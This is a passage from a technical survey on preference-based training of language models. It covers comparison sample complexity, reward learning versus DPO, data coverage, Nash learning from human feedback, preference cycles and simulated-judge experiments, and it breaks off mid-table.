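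The algorithm then needs no more samples than it would with true rewards, provided it can tolerate small errors in them. Leaving out logarithms, the number of comparisons is at most of order

d² / (α² × g²)

Here g is the error in reward that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the judge's curve over the possible differences in score. The eluder dimension d limits how often the candidates can disagree about a new output after agreeing on earlier ones. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features. One factor of d comes from the number of outputs that need judging, and the other from the number of times each must be judged.

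The number of samples does not appear in this formula, so training can run for longer without asking the judge more questions. A simpler design asks the judge about every sample, but then the judge's workload grows with training, and each question delays training until the answer arrives. Another simpler design avoids the delay by fitting the whole reward function beforehand, as the InstructGPT team did. But without a good existing dataset, someone must first find outputs worth judging, and Wang and colleagues point out that this search can be as hard as the original problem.

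Wang and colleagues describe learning from preferences as adding little or no overhead. That is right for the number of samples, but less so for the number of comparisons the judge must make. For one prompt with N unrelated outputs, reinforcement learning on ratings needs at most about N/ε² ratings to come within ε of the best policy, while the interface may need N²/(α²ε²) comparisons. With 100 outputs and scores spanning one point, α is 0.197 and the interface's figure is about 2,600 times larger. Both figures are upper limits, so a better algorithm might close much of the gap. Wang and colleagues show one way to do so, which is to rebuild a particular algorithm so that it fits its candidates directly to the judge's preferences. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to d, where the interface would have needed d³.

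The dependence on the slope α is harder to avoid. Widening the range of scores from 1 point to 3 multiplies the interface's limit by 19, and widening it to 9 multiplies the limit by about 2.5 million. In tasks where rewards add up over many steps, the number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture that a finer analysis would avoid it.

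If the judge ranks K outputs at once and follows the Plackett-Luce model, the number of questions falls by a factor of about K. The proof puts several copies of the same two outputs into one ranking, because the model treats each pair of copies as an independent comparison. Wang and colleagues doubt that a person would rank the copies independently, so the reduction may not hold for human judges.

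### What comparisons cannot reveal

Two of their lemmas describe cases in which no number of comparisons is enough. In one, nobody knows the shape of the judge's curve. Suppose the best of three outputs beats the middle one 70 per cent of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80 per cent, and the best beats the worst 90.3 per cent. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these rates with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, but a curve made of straight line segments fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

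A policy that produces the best output 61 per cent of the time and the worst 39 per cent of the time averages −0.02 under the Bradley-Terry scores, which is worse than the 0 from always producing the middle output. Under the other scores it averages 0.005, which is better. The published example swaps the two percentages, which would make the middle output better under both sets of scores. Both curves predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts cannot show which policy is better.

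The other lemma concerns a judge who always picks the better output. Such a judge's verdicts show the order of the outputs but not the distances between their scores. With three outputs, for example, scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the verdicts perfectly, and so do scores of 1, 0 and −0.5. Yet an even mixture of the best and worst outputs is worse than the middle one under the first set of scores and better under the second.

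Accurate ratings would settle both cases. However, the distances between ratings matter only when a policy has to trade one output against another. If the policy can produce the best output every time, the order is enough. Training a text generator does involve such trade-offs, because of the KL penalty and because a change that improves the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another.

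### Why a fitted reward needs pessimism

Wang and colleagues' interface can ask the judge a new question whenever its candidates disagree, but offline training can use only the comparisons it already has. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed offline training for a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the best-fitting weights predict the score differences between the compared outputs with a typical error of order √(d/n).

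Zhu and colleagues prove that in some problems, a policy that always picks the output with the highest fitted score has an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

The three summaries with true scores of 3, 1 and 0 show how this can happen. Suppose the dataset has thousands of comparisons of A with B but only one of B with C. C has a 27 per cent chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the best fit gives C the highest score the model allows, and the policy always produces C, which is 3 points worse than A. The expected loss is about 0.8 points, and further comparisons of A with B do not reduce it. Choosing the maximum makes the problem worse, because it tends to select outputs whose scores are too high by chance.

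The remedy is to be pessimistic and judge each output by the low end of the scores that the data allow. A single win leaves C's range of possible scores so wide that its low end falls well below A's. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the data cover the relevant outputs well enough, a pessimistic fit brings the policy within order √(d/n) of the best, and no method can improve on this rate.

They suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training can serve the same purpose. It is an imperfect substitute because it depends on how often the starting policy produced an output, not on how many comparisons included that output. In the example, suppose the fit gives C a score of 10 and the other two their true scores. With a uniform starting policy and β at 1, the penalised policy still produces C 99.9 per cent of the time. The penalty works better when the compared outputs come from the starting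 policy, because outputs that are rare in the data are then usually rare under that policy too.

Zhu and colleagues also compared two ways of using a ranking: splitting it into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, and fitting the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce formula. Both approach the right weights as the data grows. With enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives the smaller random error, so it gets more information from each ranking if the judge's rankings follow the formula.

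### Counting features

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, extended this kind of analysis to DPO. Both methods receive the same n Bradley-Terry comparisons. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, the policy is a log-linear model with d_P features, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Nika and colleagues first assume that training finds the exact optimum of each loss. The average true reward then falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

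- √(d_R/n) for reward learning
- d_P/(βn) for DPO

Both methods also pay for the KL penalty itself, by up to β times the divergence of the best policy from the starting one.

With 100 features in each model and β at 0.1, the error term for a thousand comparisons is 0.32 for reward learning and 1 for DPO. Both terms are 0.1 at ten thousand comparisons, and at a hundred thousand they are 0.03 and 0.01. DPO's term falls faster because n is not under a square root, so at a fixed β it is the smaller of the two once n exceeds d/β².

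But β can be chosen, and its value affects the methods differently. In reward learning, β can in theory be set to zero, which removes the penalty's contribution to the error. DPO's error has β in the denominator, so a very small β makes it very large. The best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), which gives an error of the same order. At that setting, the difference between the methods depends on which model needs fewer features.

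Even when β is zero, the full formula is consistent with the failure of Zhu and colleagues' unpenalised policy. It multiplies √(d_R/n) by a factor that measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features. When C appears in only one comparison, that factor grows about as fast as √n and cancels the improvement from increasing n.

Nika and colleagues also argue that reward learning does better when n is smaller than the number of features, d, which they consider the usual situation for large language models. Their formulas give little support for this. When n is smaller than d, √(d/n) is above 1, which is more than the whole range of the reward, and the theorem for DPO requires n to be large.

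They next consider a true reward that the features cannot represent exactly, where the best available approximation is off by at most ε_app. Reward learning then has an extra error of up to 2ε_app that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra error is at most the smaller of 2ε_app and a term proportional to β × KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), where π* is the ideal penalised policy and π_θ* is the nearest one the features can express. If β shrinks as 1/√n, this second term can vanish, provided the divergence stays bounded. That is a strong condition, because π* concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as β falls. If π_θ* cannot do the same, the divergence may grow as fast as β shrinks.

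Nika and colleagues also prove that both methods converge exponentially fast when training approaches the optimum step by step. They use ordinary gradient descent for DPO and for fitting the reward. To train the policy on that reward, they use a version of natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to the features. In their formulas, DPO takes about n/β steps to reduce its remaining error by a fixed factor, while fitting the reward takes about n. With a small β, DPO therefore needs more computation as well as more data.

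### Strong and weak models

The theorems in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cover a wider range of models. Shi and colleagues measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty, which both methods are designed to maximise. They first assume unlimited comparisons, so only the limits of the models matter. They call a reward model strong if it can represent the true reward, and a policy model strong if it can represent the policy that maximises this measure.

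| Reward model | Policy model | Result with unlimited comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Strong | Weak | Reward learning finds the best available policy, and DPO can fall short of it |
| Weak | Strong | DPO reaches the optimum, and reward learning can fall short of it |
| Weak | Weak | Equal if both models can express the same differences in score, otherwise either can win |

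The strict gaps in both mixed cases come from one small example. It has three outputs, two good ones with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. The starting policy is uniform, and the bad output's features lie halfway between those of the good ones. A log-linear policy on these features must give the bad output a probability equal to the geometric mean of the good outputs' probabilities, so it can make the bad output rare only by making one of the good ones even rarer.

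With the true reward and β at 0.1, reinforcement learning makes that trade, putting nearly all the probability on one good output and getting a penalised reward of 0.89. DPO stays at the uniform policy and gets 0.67. The two good outputs tie, so favouring one makes the fit to those verdicts worse. A policy that better fits one good output's wins over the bad one also fits the other's wins less well. DPO finds the policy that best predicts the verdicts, which may not be the policy with the highest reward when no available policy predicts them all.

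When the reward model is restricted instead of the policy, it has to score the bad output at the average of the good ones. Its best fit gives all three outputs the same score, so reinforcement learning can't improve the policy and stays at 0.67, while DPO reaches the optimum of 0.96.

Fresh samples do not always improve DPO when the policy is weak. In a numerical example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, Shi and colleagues found that online DPO reached the same poor policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling rule designed to imitate reinforcement learning. When the policy and reward models were weak in the same way and the rewards were 24, 12 and 0, online DPO beat both offline DPO and reward learning, because its comparisons came from the current policy and it therefore fitted the differences that mattered most for that policy.

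The examples behind the last row of the table prove that neither method always wins, but some are contrived. In one, the reward model can represent only a single function, so there is nothing to learn. Reward learning still beats DPO, 0.73 to 0.67, because that function happens to be useful. In another, DPO wins by about five millionths of a point.

Which row describes real language models depends on what each network has to represent. A reward model reads the finished text, while a policy chooses one token at a time. The right probability for an early token depends on every possible continuation and on how likely the starting policy is to write each one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the policy has the harder task when the two networks are the same size. Swamy and colleagues have proposed a related explanation, that checking a text is simpler than generating it, and "Language-model experiments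 with fresh samples and new feedback" covers the evidence. InstructGPT's networks differed in size, though, with 6 billion parameters in the reward model and 175 billion in the largest policy.

### When the reward is simple

The difference between judging a whole text and choosing its tokens can also affect how much data each method needs, even when both models are strong. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token texts. In their proof, the score of the first token depends on only k of its d features, with k much smaller than d. The first token also affects how high the second can score, and this effect depends on all d features.

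A reward model can keep the two parts separate. It needs k nonzero weights for the first token, and a fit that penalises nonzero weights can find them with relatively few comparisons. The policy has to account for the first token's consequences when choosing it, so its weights combine the simple part with the complicated one, and nearly all of them are nonzero. Shi and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in score differences is at most of order √(k log d / n) for reward learning and at least of order d/n for DPO.

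The size of the advantage depends heavily on n. The table takes d as 10,000 and k as 10, and ignores the constants.

| Comparisons | Upper limit for reward learning | Lower limit for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 1,090,000 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The theorem guarantees reward learning a sevenfold advantage at 20,000 comparisons, but no advantage near a million. The last row is consistent with either reward learning or DPO doing better, and fitting the reward without the penalty on nonzero weights also gives an error of order d/n.

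An accurate reward matters only because it helps produce a good policy, and the corresponding theorem for policies is weaker. Reward learning's shortfall in penalised reward is at most of order (k log d / n)^(1/4), while DPO's is still at least of order d/n, and each bound is multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Ignoring those factors, the bounds at 20,000 comparisons are 0.26 for reward learning and 0.5 for DPO, and reward learning's guaranteed advantage ends near 48,000 comparisons. The InstructGPT team's rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, so these numbers are fairly close to practice, although nobody knows d and k for a real reward.

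The construction also helps reward learning by supplying the correct weights for the second token, which ordinary training does not do, and it relies on a penalty that standard reward models lack. The complicated part of the policy's weights follows from the starting policy and the known features, so a version of DPO that penalised departures from that part could in principle reduce the feedback needed by the same amount. In a real language model, calculating that part would mean averaging over possible continuations after every token, which takes far too much computation to do exactly.

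### The tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 774 million parameters, using prompts and comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. An existing reward model for harmlessness served as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers, using the dataset's safety labels. They ran every experiment three times.

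The results matched the table. Reward-based training did better with a perfect reward and a weakened policy, and online DPO did better with a weakened reward and a full policy. Online DPO also did better when both were weakened, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a reward model that was too weak. When they multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, online DPO fell further behind at the larger scales. They had predicted this from a theorem showing that online DPO's updates approximate reinforcement learning only while the errors in its implicit reward are small compared with the slope of the judge's curve. That slope can become very small when rewards are large.

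These experiments gave the methods unequal feedback. In the strong-reward tests, reward-based training used the true reward. In the weak-reward tests, DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for freshly sampled pairs, while the reward model had learned from a fixed set of different labels. DPO may have won there as much because of better feedback as because of the reward model's limits. For stability, Shi and colleagues also replaced PPO in the reward-based method with a regression that matches differences in implicit reward to differences in reward.

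Shi and colleagues ran a separate, fairer test of data efficiency. They trained the same starting model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either as a reward model or through DPO. The labels marked which response was safer or which was better. As the amount of data decreased, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. This agrees with the theorem for sparse rewards, but they did not check whether the reward was sparse, and they did not tune the training settings extensively.

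### How much of the output space the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies which outputs the comparisons have to include. The previous section showed that comparisons of A with B leave DPO free to give C any probability. The paper proves that this problem persists even when DPO's implicit reward is almost exactly right, in absolute terms, for every output the starting policy can produce.

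Suppose the starting policy produces each of two equally good outputs half the time and never produces a third, and that β is 1. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 for both, their probabilities fall to 0.45 each, and the remaining 0.10 goes to the third output. Because the starting policy gave that output zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised reward is minus infinity. IPO fails in the same way. Real language models give every text some probability, which keeps the divergence finite, but it can still be very large.

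Offline contrastive training, which includes DPO and IPO, therefore needs what Song and colleagues call global coverage, meaning that for some number C, no policy can make any output more than C times as probable as the starting policy does. Since a policy could put all its probability on any single text, every possible text must have a starting probability of at least 1/C, so C must be at least the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 texts of 53 tokens, the maximum length in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment. If global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward, but a C as large as 10^249 makes this guarantee useless.

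Reinforcement learning on a reward model needs only local coverage, which applies the same condition to policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy. This is enough because training cannot leave that region. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the starting policy, whose penalty is zero. If fitted rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy can gain at most 2R in reward, so β times its divergence from the starting policy is at most 2R.

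Local coverage can still be a demanding requirement. If the policy is optimised exactly, the formula for π* implies that no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of e^(S/β), where S is the range of the fitted rewards. When S is 3, this factor is about 20 for β = 1 and about 10^13 for β = 0.1. The second factor is much smaller than 10^249 but still far too large for a useful guarantee.

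The result also depends on the fitted reward being bounded. Reinforcement learning would go just as badly wrong if the reward model gave an unseen output an enormous score. Song and colleagues argue that such scores are unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable bound, since the logarithm of a probability ratio can take any value.

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) applies the DPO loss to the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting policy. The penalty is computed on fresh samples, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate with GPT-4 as the judge was 50.5 per cent, against 44.4 for DPO, and its divergence from the starting policy was 49, against 69. A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed a similar improvement. HyPO's win rate was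 still below published results for PPO, but the experiment shows that some of the benefit of online training can come from fresh outputs without a reward model or new judgements.

The coverage condition is also too strict for models that generalise. Suppose three outputs lie along a line in feature space, the starting policy is uniform and β is 1. If the middle output beats the left one 73 per cent of the time, DPO on a log-linear policy lowers the middle output's probability to 0.24 and the left one's to 0.09. It raises the right one's to 0.67, although nobody has judged that output. Song and colleagues use a similar example to explain why DPO often makes both the winner and the loser of a comparison less probable. DPO relies here on shared features instead of coverage, so its extrapolation is right only if the true scores continue along the same line.

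### Assumptions behind the proofs

Most of these formulas depend on d, the number of features, and assume the features are fixed in advance. In a language model, training changes the features along with the weights, and there is no agreed way to calculate d for a network with billions of parameters. The proofs are more useful for comparisons, such as whether the reward or the policy is simpler to learn, than for estimating how many queries a method will need.

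Apart from Nika and colleagues' results on step-by-step training, these proofs also assume that training reaches the optimum of each loss. DPO's loss is comparatively easy to optimise, while PPO depends on noisy samples and a value model that must be learned. A guarantee that assumes optimal reinforcement learning may therefore overstate what developers get from it in practice.

The proofs assume that a judge's errors are independent and follow a known curve, so asking the same question 100 times gives 100 separate pieces of evidence. But a person asked twice may remember their first answer, and a bias towards longer texts would affect every answer in the same direction, so repetition would not remove it. Ratings can have the same bias, and none of these theorems compares preferences with ratings when both have realistic errors.

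Finally, a judge whose preferences form a cycle has no hidden score to recover. The section "Proofs about judgements that no single score can represent" covers this case.

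## Proofs about judgements that no single score can represent

Suppose three readers rank the same three summaries from best to worst. One ranks them ABC, another BCA, and the third CAB. If a randomly chosen reader judges each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give this example of a group whose preferences form a cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent.

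No set of hidden scores can produce these win rates. If the readers judge each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts a 50 per cent win rate in every comparison. With equal scores, neither reinforcement learning nor exact DPO changes the policy. A policy that starts by producing A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each will therefore keep those proportions, even though a policy that always produces C would beat it 62 per cent of the time.

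The fit also depends on which pairs the readers see. Suppose the texts they compare come from a policy that produces B 80 per cent of the time. A and C are then compared mostly with B, which tends to lose to A and beat C. The best fit puts A 0.48 points above B and B 0.48 above C. It predicts that A beats C 72 per cent of the time, but C beats A 67 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores always depend on the sampling when the Bradley-Terry model cannot match the true win rates.

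A preference model avoids the problem by taking both texts as input and returning the probability that one is preferred to the other. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each text a vector instead of a number and combines two vectors into a score that changes sign when the texts are swapped. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, can reproduce the cycle exactly.

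### A policy that no other policy beats

In a cycle there is no best output for training to aim at. Munos and colleagues aim instead for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π beats π′)

Here P(π beats π′) is the chance that an output from π beats an output from π′. The formula describes a game in which two players each choose a policy. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. An equilibrium policy always exists if policies can mix outputs at random. In the cycle, this policy produces each summary a third of the time, so every opponent wins half its comparisons. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and there is no KL penalty, the policy always produces the highest-scoring output, as it would under reward training.

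A small change in readers' preferences can affect the two targets very differently. Suppose 34 readers rank the summaries A, B, C, while 33 rank them B, C, A and 33 rank them C, A, B. A then gets a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score than B or C, so reward training without a penalty produces only A, which loses to C 66 per cent of the time. The Nash policy stays close to equal thirds, producing A, B and C with probabilities 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture better reflects the diversity of preferences. But about a third of readers get their favourite summary under either policy, because the mixture is not matched to the person reading.

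With a KL penalty, each player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β × KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

and the equilibrium is unique. It satisfies the earlier formula for the best penalised policy, with each output's win rate against π* itself as the reward. For the policy that started with A at 80 per cent, and β at 0.1, the equilibrium is 0.63 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.30 for C. Probability has moved to C, the summary that beats A.

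The penalty also makes the targets differ when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Suppose three outputs have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and the policy can produce the best one only if it produces the worst one twice as often. That mixture has an average score of 0.73, higher than the middle output's 0.69, but the middle output wins 50.5 per cent of comparisons with the mixture.

### Nash-MD and self-play

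Munos and colleagues' algorithm for finding the equilibrium, Nash-MD, repeats three steps with a step size η.

1. Blend the current policy with the starting one, giving each output a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Find each output's chance of beating an output from the blend.
3. Multiply each output's probability in the blend by e^(η × that chance), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

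If the step size shrinks suitably, the divergence of the equilibrium from the policy after T updates is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). About 80 updates guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 when β is 1, and about 8,000 do when β is 0.1. The proof assumes that there are few enough outputs to update one by one and that each one's win rate is known exactly.

A language model needs an approximation. It samples one output y from the current policy and another, y′, from the blend, and a preference model estimates the chance that y wins. The policy-gradient update then uses

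P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

in place of the reward minus its baseline. This is reinforcement learning with a win-rate reward, measured against an opponent that changes during training.

In self-play, the opponent is the current policy. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, SPO, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Self-play can cycle, however. When the policy mostly produces A, the update favours C. Once C is common, it favours B, and then A again. Standard proofs show that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, but using that average means storing many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues note that a later proof by Shani and colleagues covers the final policy under a KL penalty, but the rate of convergence depends on the smallest probability in the starting policy, which is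 tiny for a language model. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on that probability.

IPO, which maximises the win rate against the policy that supplied its data, is closely related to methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies an online version that compares fresh pairs from the current policy. Munos and colleagues describe this version as approximating the Nash equilibrium through self-play. Direct preference training can therefore aim for the equilibrium too.

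### When people care by different amounts

A different problem can arise with only two texts, when the one most people prefer has the lower average benefit. Suppose 60 per cent of people get one more unit of benefit from X than from Y, and 40 per cent get five more units from Y than from X. If everyone picks the text that benefits them more, X wins 60 per cent of comparisons, but Y's average benefit is 1.4 units higher (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1).

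Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a realistic case in which a chatbot helps students apply to college. Its users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which seriously harms the students who need it.

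No method of processing the verdicts can reliably fix this, because the information is lost when people are asked only for comparisons. If the 60 per cent had preferred X by five units and the 40 per cent had preferred Y by one, the verdicts would have been the same, but X would have been the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons of every pair cannot always reveal how outputs rank by average benefit. A Nash method also picks X, so it does no better here.

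Ratings can avoid this problem if people report their benefits on a common scale. A least-squares fit to ratings converges to each text's average rating, which would then be the average benefit. That condition is hard to meet, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The section "Studies of how reliably people compare and rate texts" covers willingness-to-pay labels, another attempt to record how much people care.

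Noise in the comparisons can help a fitted score rank X and Y correctly. If each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with the gaps above, the mild majority picks X only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority almost never does. X then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted score correctly puts Y first. With less noise, equivalent to doubling the gaps, X would win 53 per cent and the fitted score would again wrongly put X first.

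### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what a Bradley-Terry fit does with pooled verdicts from people who disagree. With unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score, it ranks the outputs by their average chance of winning:

Borda count of a = average over all outputs b of P(a beats b)

The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. The theorem concerns only the order of the scores, but an unpenalised policy depends only on that order.

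An output's Borda count depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose the example with X and Y also includes a third text, Z. The 60 per cent who prefer X to Y rank the texts X, Y, Z, the 40 per cent who prefer Y to X rank them Y, Z, X, and everyone picks the text they prefer in each comparison.

| Text | Wins against the other two | Borda count, counting a tie with itself |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 0.57 |
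| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 0.63 |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 0.30 |

The Bradley-Terry fit now puts Y first and predicts that Y beats X 58 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 40. Y's easy wins over Z have raised its score. X beats both rivals, so there is no cycle, and a Nash policy would always produce X. The error comes from fitting all the comparisons with one score. It happens to favour the text with the higher average benefit, but if everyone had placed Z between X and Y, X would have stayed first.

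A single judge can also produce a reversal like this. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Xing gives an example with a judge who notices some differences more easily than others. The judge usually picks the better text in each of the three pairs, but does so much more consistently in one of them, and the fitted scores rank the second-best text first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit does rank outputs by average benefit when people's departures from the average are independent from one output to the next and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. Differences in taste that affect every text about equally may come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example does not, because the grant matters a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest.

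### How much benefit each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured these losses by distortion. This is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any allowed policy could achieve to the average benefit of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means a method can lose half the achievable benefit.

In their model, each person's benefit from a text lies between 0 and 1, and the person prefers x to y with probability σ(λ × (benefit of x − benefit of y)). The number λ, which they write as β, sets how sharply people choose. At λ = 4.6, a person picks a worthless text over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time. With unlimited comparisons, but only one from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

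D = (λ/2) × (1 + e^−λ) / (1 − e^−λ)

when there are many texts. If each person gives several comparisons, the limit still applies to any method that rarely picks a text that loses to every other.

To see why, suppose that λ = 4.6 and 19 per cent of people get a benefit of 1 from one special text and nothing from the rest. The other 81 per cent get nothing from the special text and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one balance, so the verdicts on every pair split almost exactly 50 to 50. The special text gives an average benefit of 0.19 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the verdicts identifies it. Shrinking the majority's benefit towards zero, while adjusting the shares to keep the split even, brings the ratio of these averages up to D.

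Nash learning achieves a distortion of exactly D, regardless of the starting policy, the limit on KL divergence or the choice of pairs. Reward-based training has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion is always greater than D but at most D².

| λ | Chance of picking a worthless text over a perfect one | Nash learning, and the limit for any method | Upper bound for reward training without a KL limit |
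|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds separate the two sources of loss. A worst-case distortion of up to D comes from asking each person for a comparison, since it remains even with unlimited data and the best possible method. Any distortion beyond D comes from fitting one score. Gölz and colleagues find the same distortion for DPO and reward-based training because they consider one prompt at a time and let the policy take any form. Their analysis therefore leaves out the limits on real networks that separated the two methods in the previous section.

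With a KL limit, reward training's distortion can grow exponentially with λ. In an example with λ = 10 and three texts, a, b and c, one person in 5,000 gets a benefit of 1 from b and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. If c appears in the comparisons tens of thousands of times as often as a or b, the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on their rare wins against c. Because of the few people who benefit from b, it beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher score than a. If the starting policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit allows the trained policy to shift freely between a and b but not to make c common, reward training chooses b. The average benefit is then 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for a.

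That example needs compared texts that are very unlike the starting policy's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared texts come from the starting policy, as they often do in practice. They also prove that the distortion has no upper limit if the two texts in a pair are not drawn independently.

### How often preferences cycle

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in its probabilistic model of preferences, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows. This is one theoretical answer to a developer who thinks cycles are rare or mostly noise, although a single cycle among thousands of texts may do little harm.

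Xing measured cycles in 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, treating each model as one item and leaving out ties. A single score can fit win rates exactly only if their log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the cycle of A, B and C they add up to 2.08. In the Arena votes, the part of the log-odds that no score could fit made up 4.2 per cent of their total squared size. Noise alone would have produced 2.5 per cent on average, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). After a correction for noise, the best single score lost about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For the cycle of A, B and C the loss is 0.08 bits, about 60 times as much. Xing adds that pooling different people and prompts can create such patterns.

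Even where cycles exist, they may not involve the best options. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) selected a set of models from an Arena dataset and found that GPT-4 beat all the others, although the data broke several stricter consistency conditions. A Nash policy choosing among those models without a penalty would always choose GPT-4. The case of the 60 and 40 per cent is unaffected because it doesn't require a cycle.

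Failing to find a cycle is weak evidence that there is none, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. The usual tests assume consistency until the data contradict it, so a small dataset will tend to pass. Toyoda's test instead assumes inconsistency, but its results so far come only from simulations.

Cycles are more visible in the judgements of models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) had three models compare long answers to questions and found that GPT-4o violated transitivity 4.7 per cent of the time, Llama 4 12.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 15.3 per cent. A judge tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples. Such counts can exaggerate the problem because they treat a near-tie that falls just the wrong way as a full violation, as *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025)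 explains. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found fewer cycles in the choices of the more capable ones. It traced some of the cycles to models favouring options in a particular position.

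## Experiments with simulated judges and few questions

The proofs leave out their constants, so only experiments can show how many judgements a particular translation or summarisation system needs. Researchers often use simulated judges in these experiments. They take source texts that already have a good human translation or summary, hide this reference from the learner, and score each output by its overlap with the reference. The learner receives only the score, or only which of two outputs scored higher. Researchers can set the simulated judge's error rate and the number of questions exactly, and run two methods on the same texts.

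The score is usually BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. ROUGE measures how much of the reference's wording a summary contains. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The same metric normally supplies the feedback and grades the trained system, so these experiments measure how efficiently a method uses the simulated judge's answers, not whether people would like the result.

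### Scores against comparisons

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP*, compared their pairwise algorithm with the older version that learns from a score for a single output. They tried four tasks: sorting news stories into four categories, reading handwritten words, finding noun phrases, and adapting a French-to-English translation system from parliamentary proceedings to news commentary. In one form of the translation task, the system re-ranked a fixed list of up to 5,000 candidates, and in the other it ran a new search after each update. The simulated judge made no mistakes. The table gives the number of judgements each method took to reach its best performance on development data, and its quality on separate test data.

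| Task and measure | Judgements, scores | Judgements, comparisons | Quality, scores | Quality, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News categories (error, lower is better) | 2.0 million | 0.5 million | 0.031 | 0.083 |
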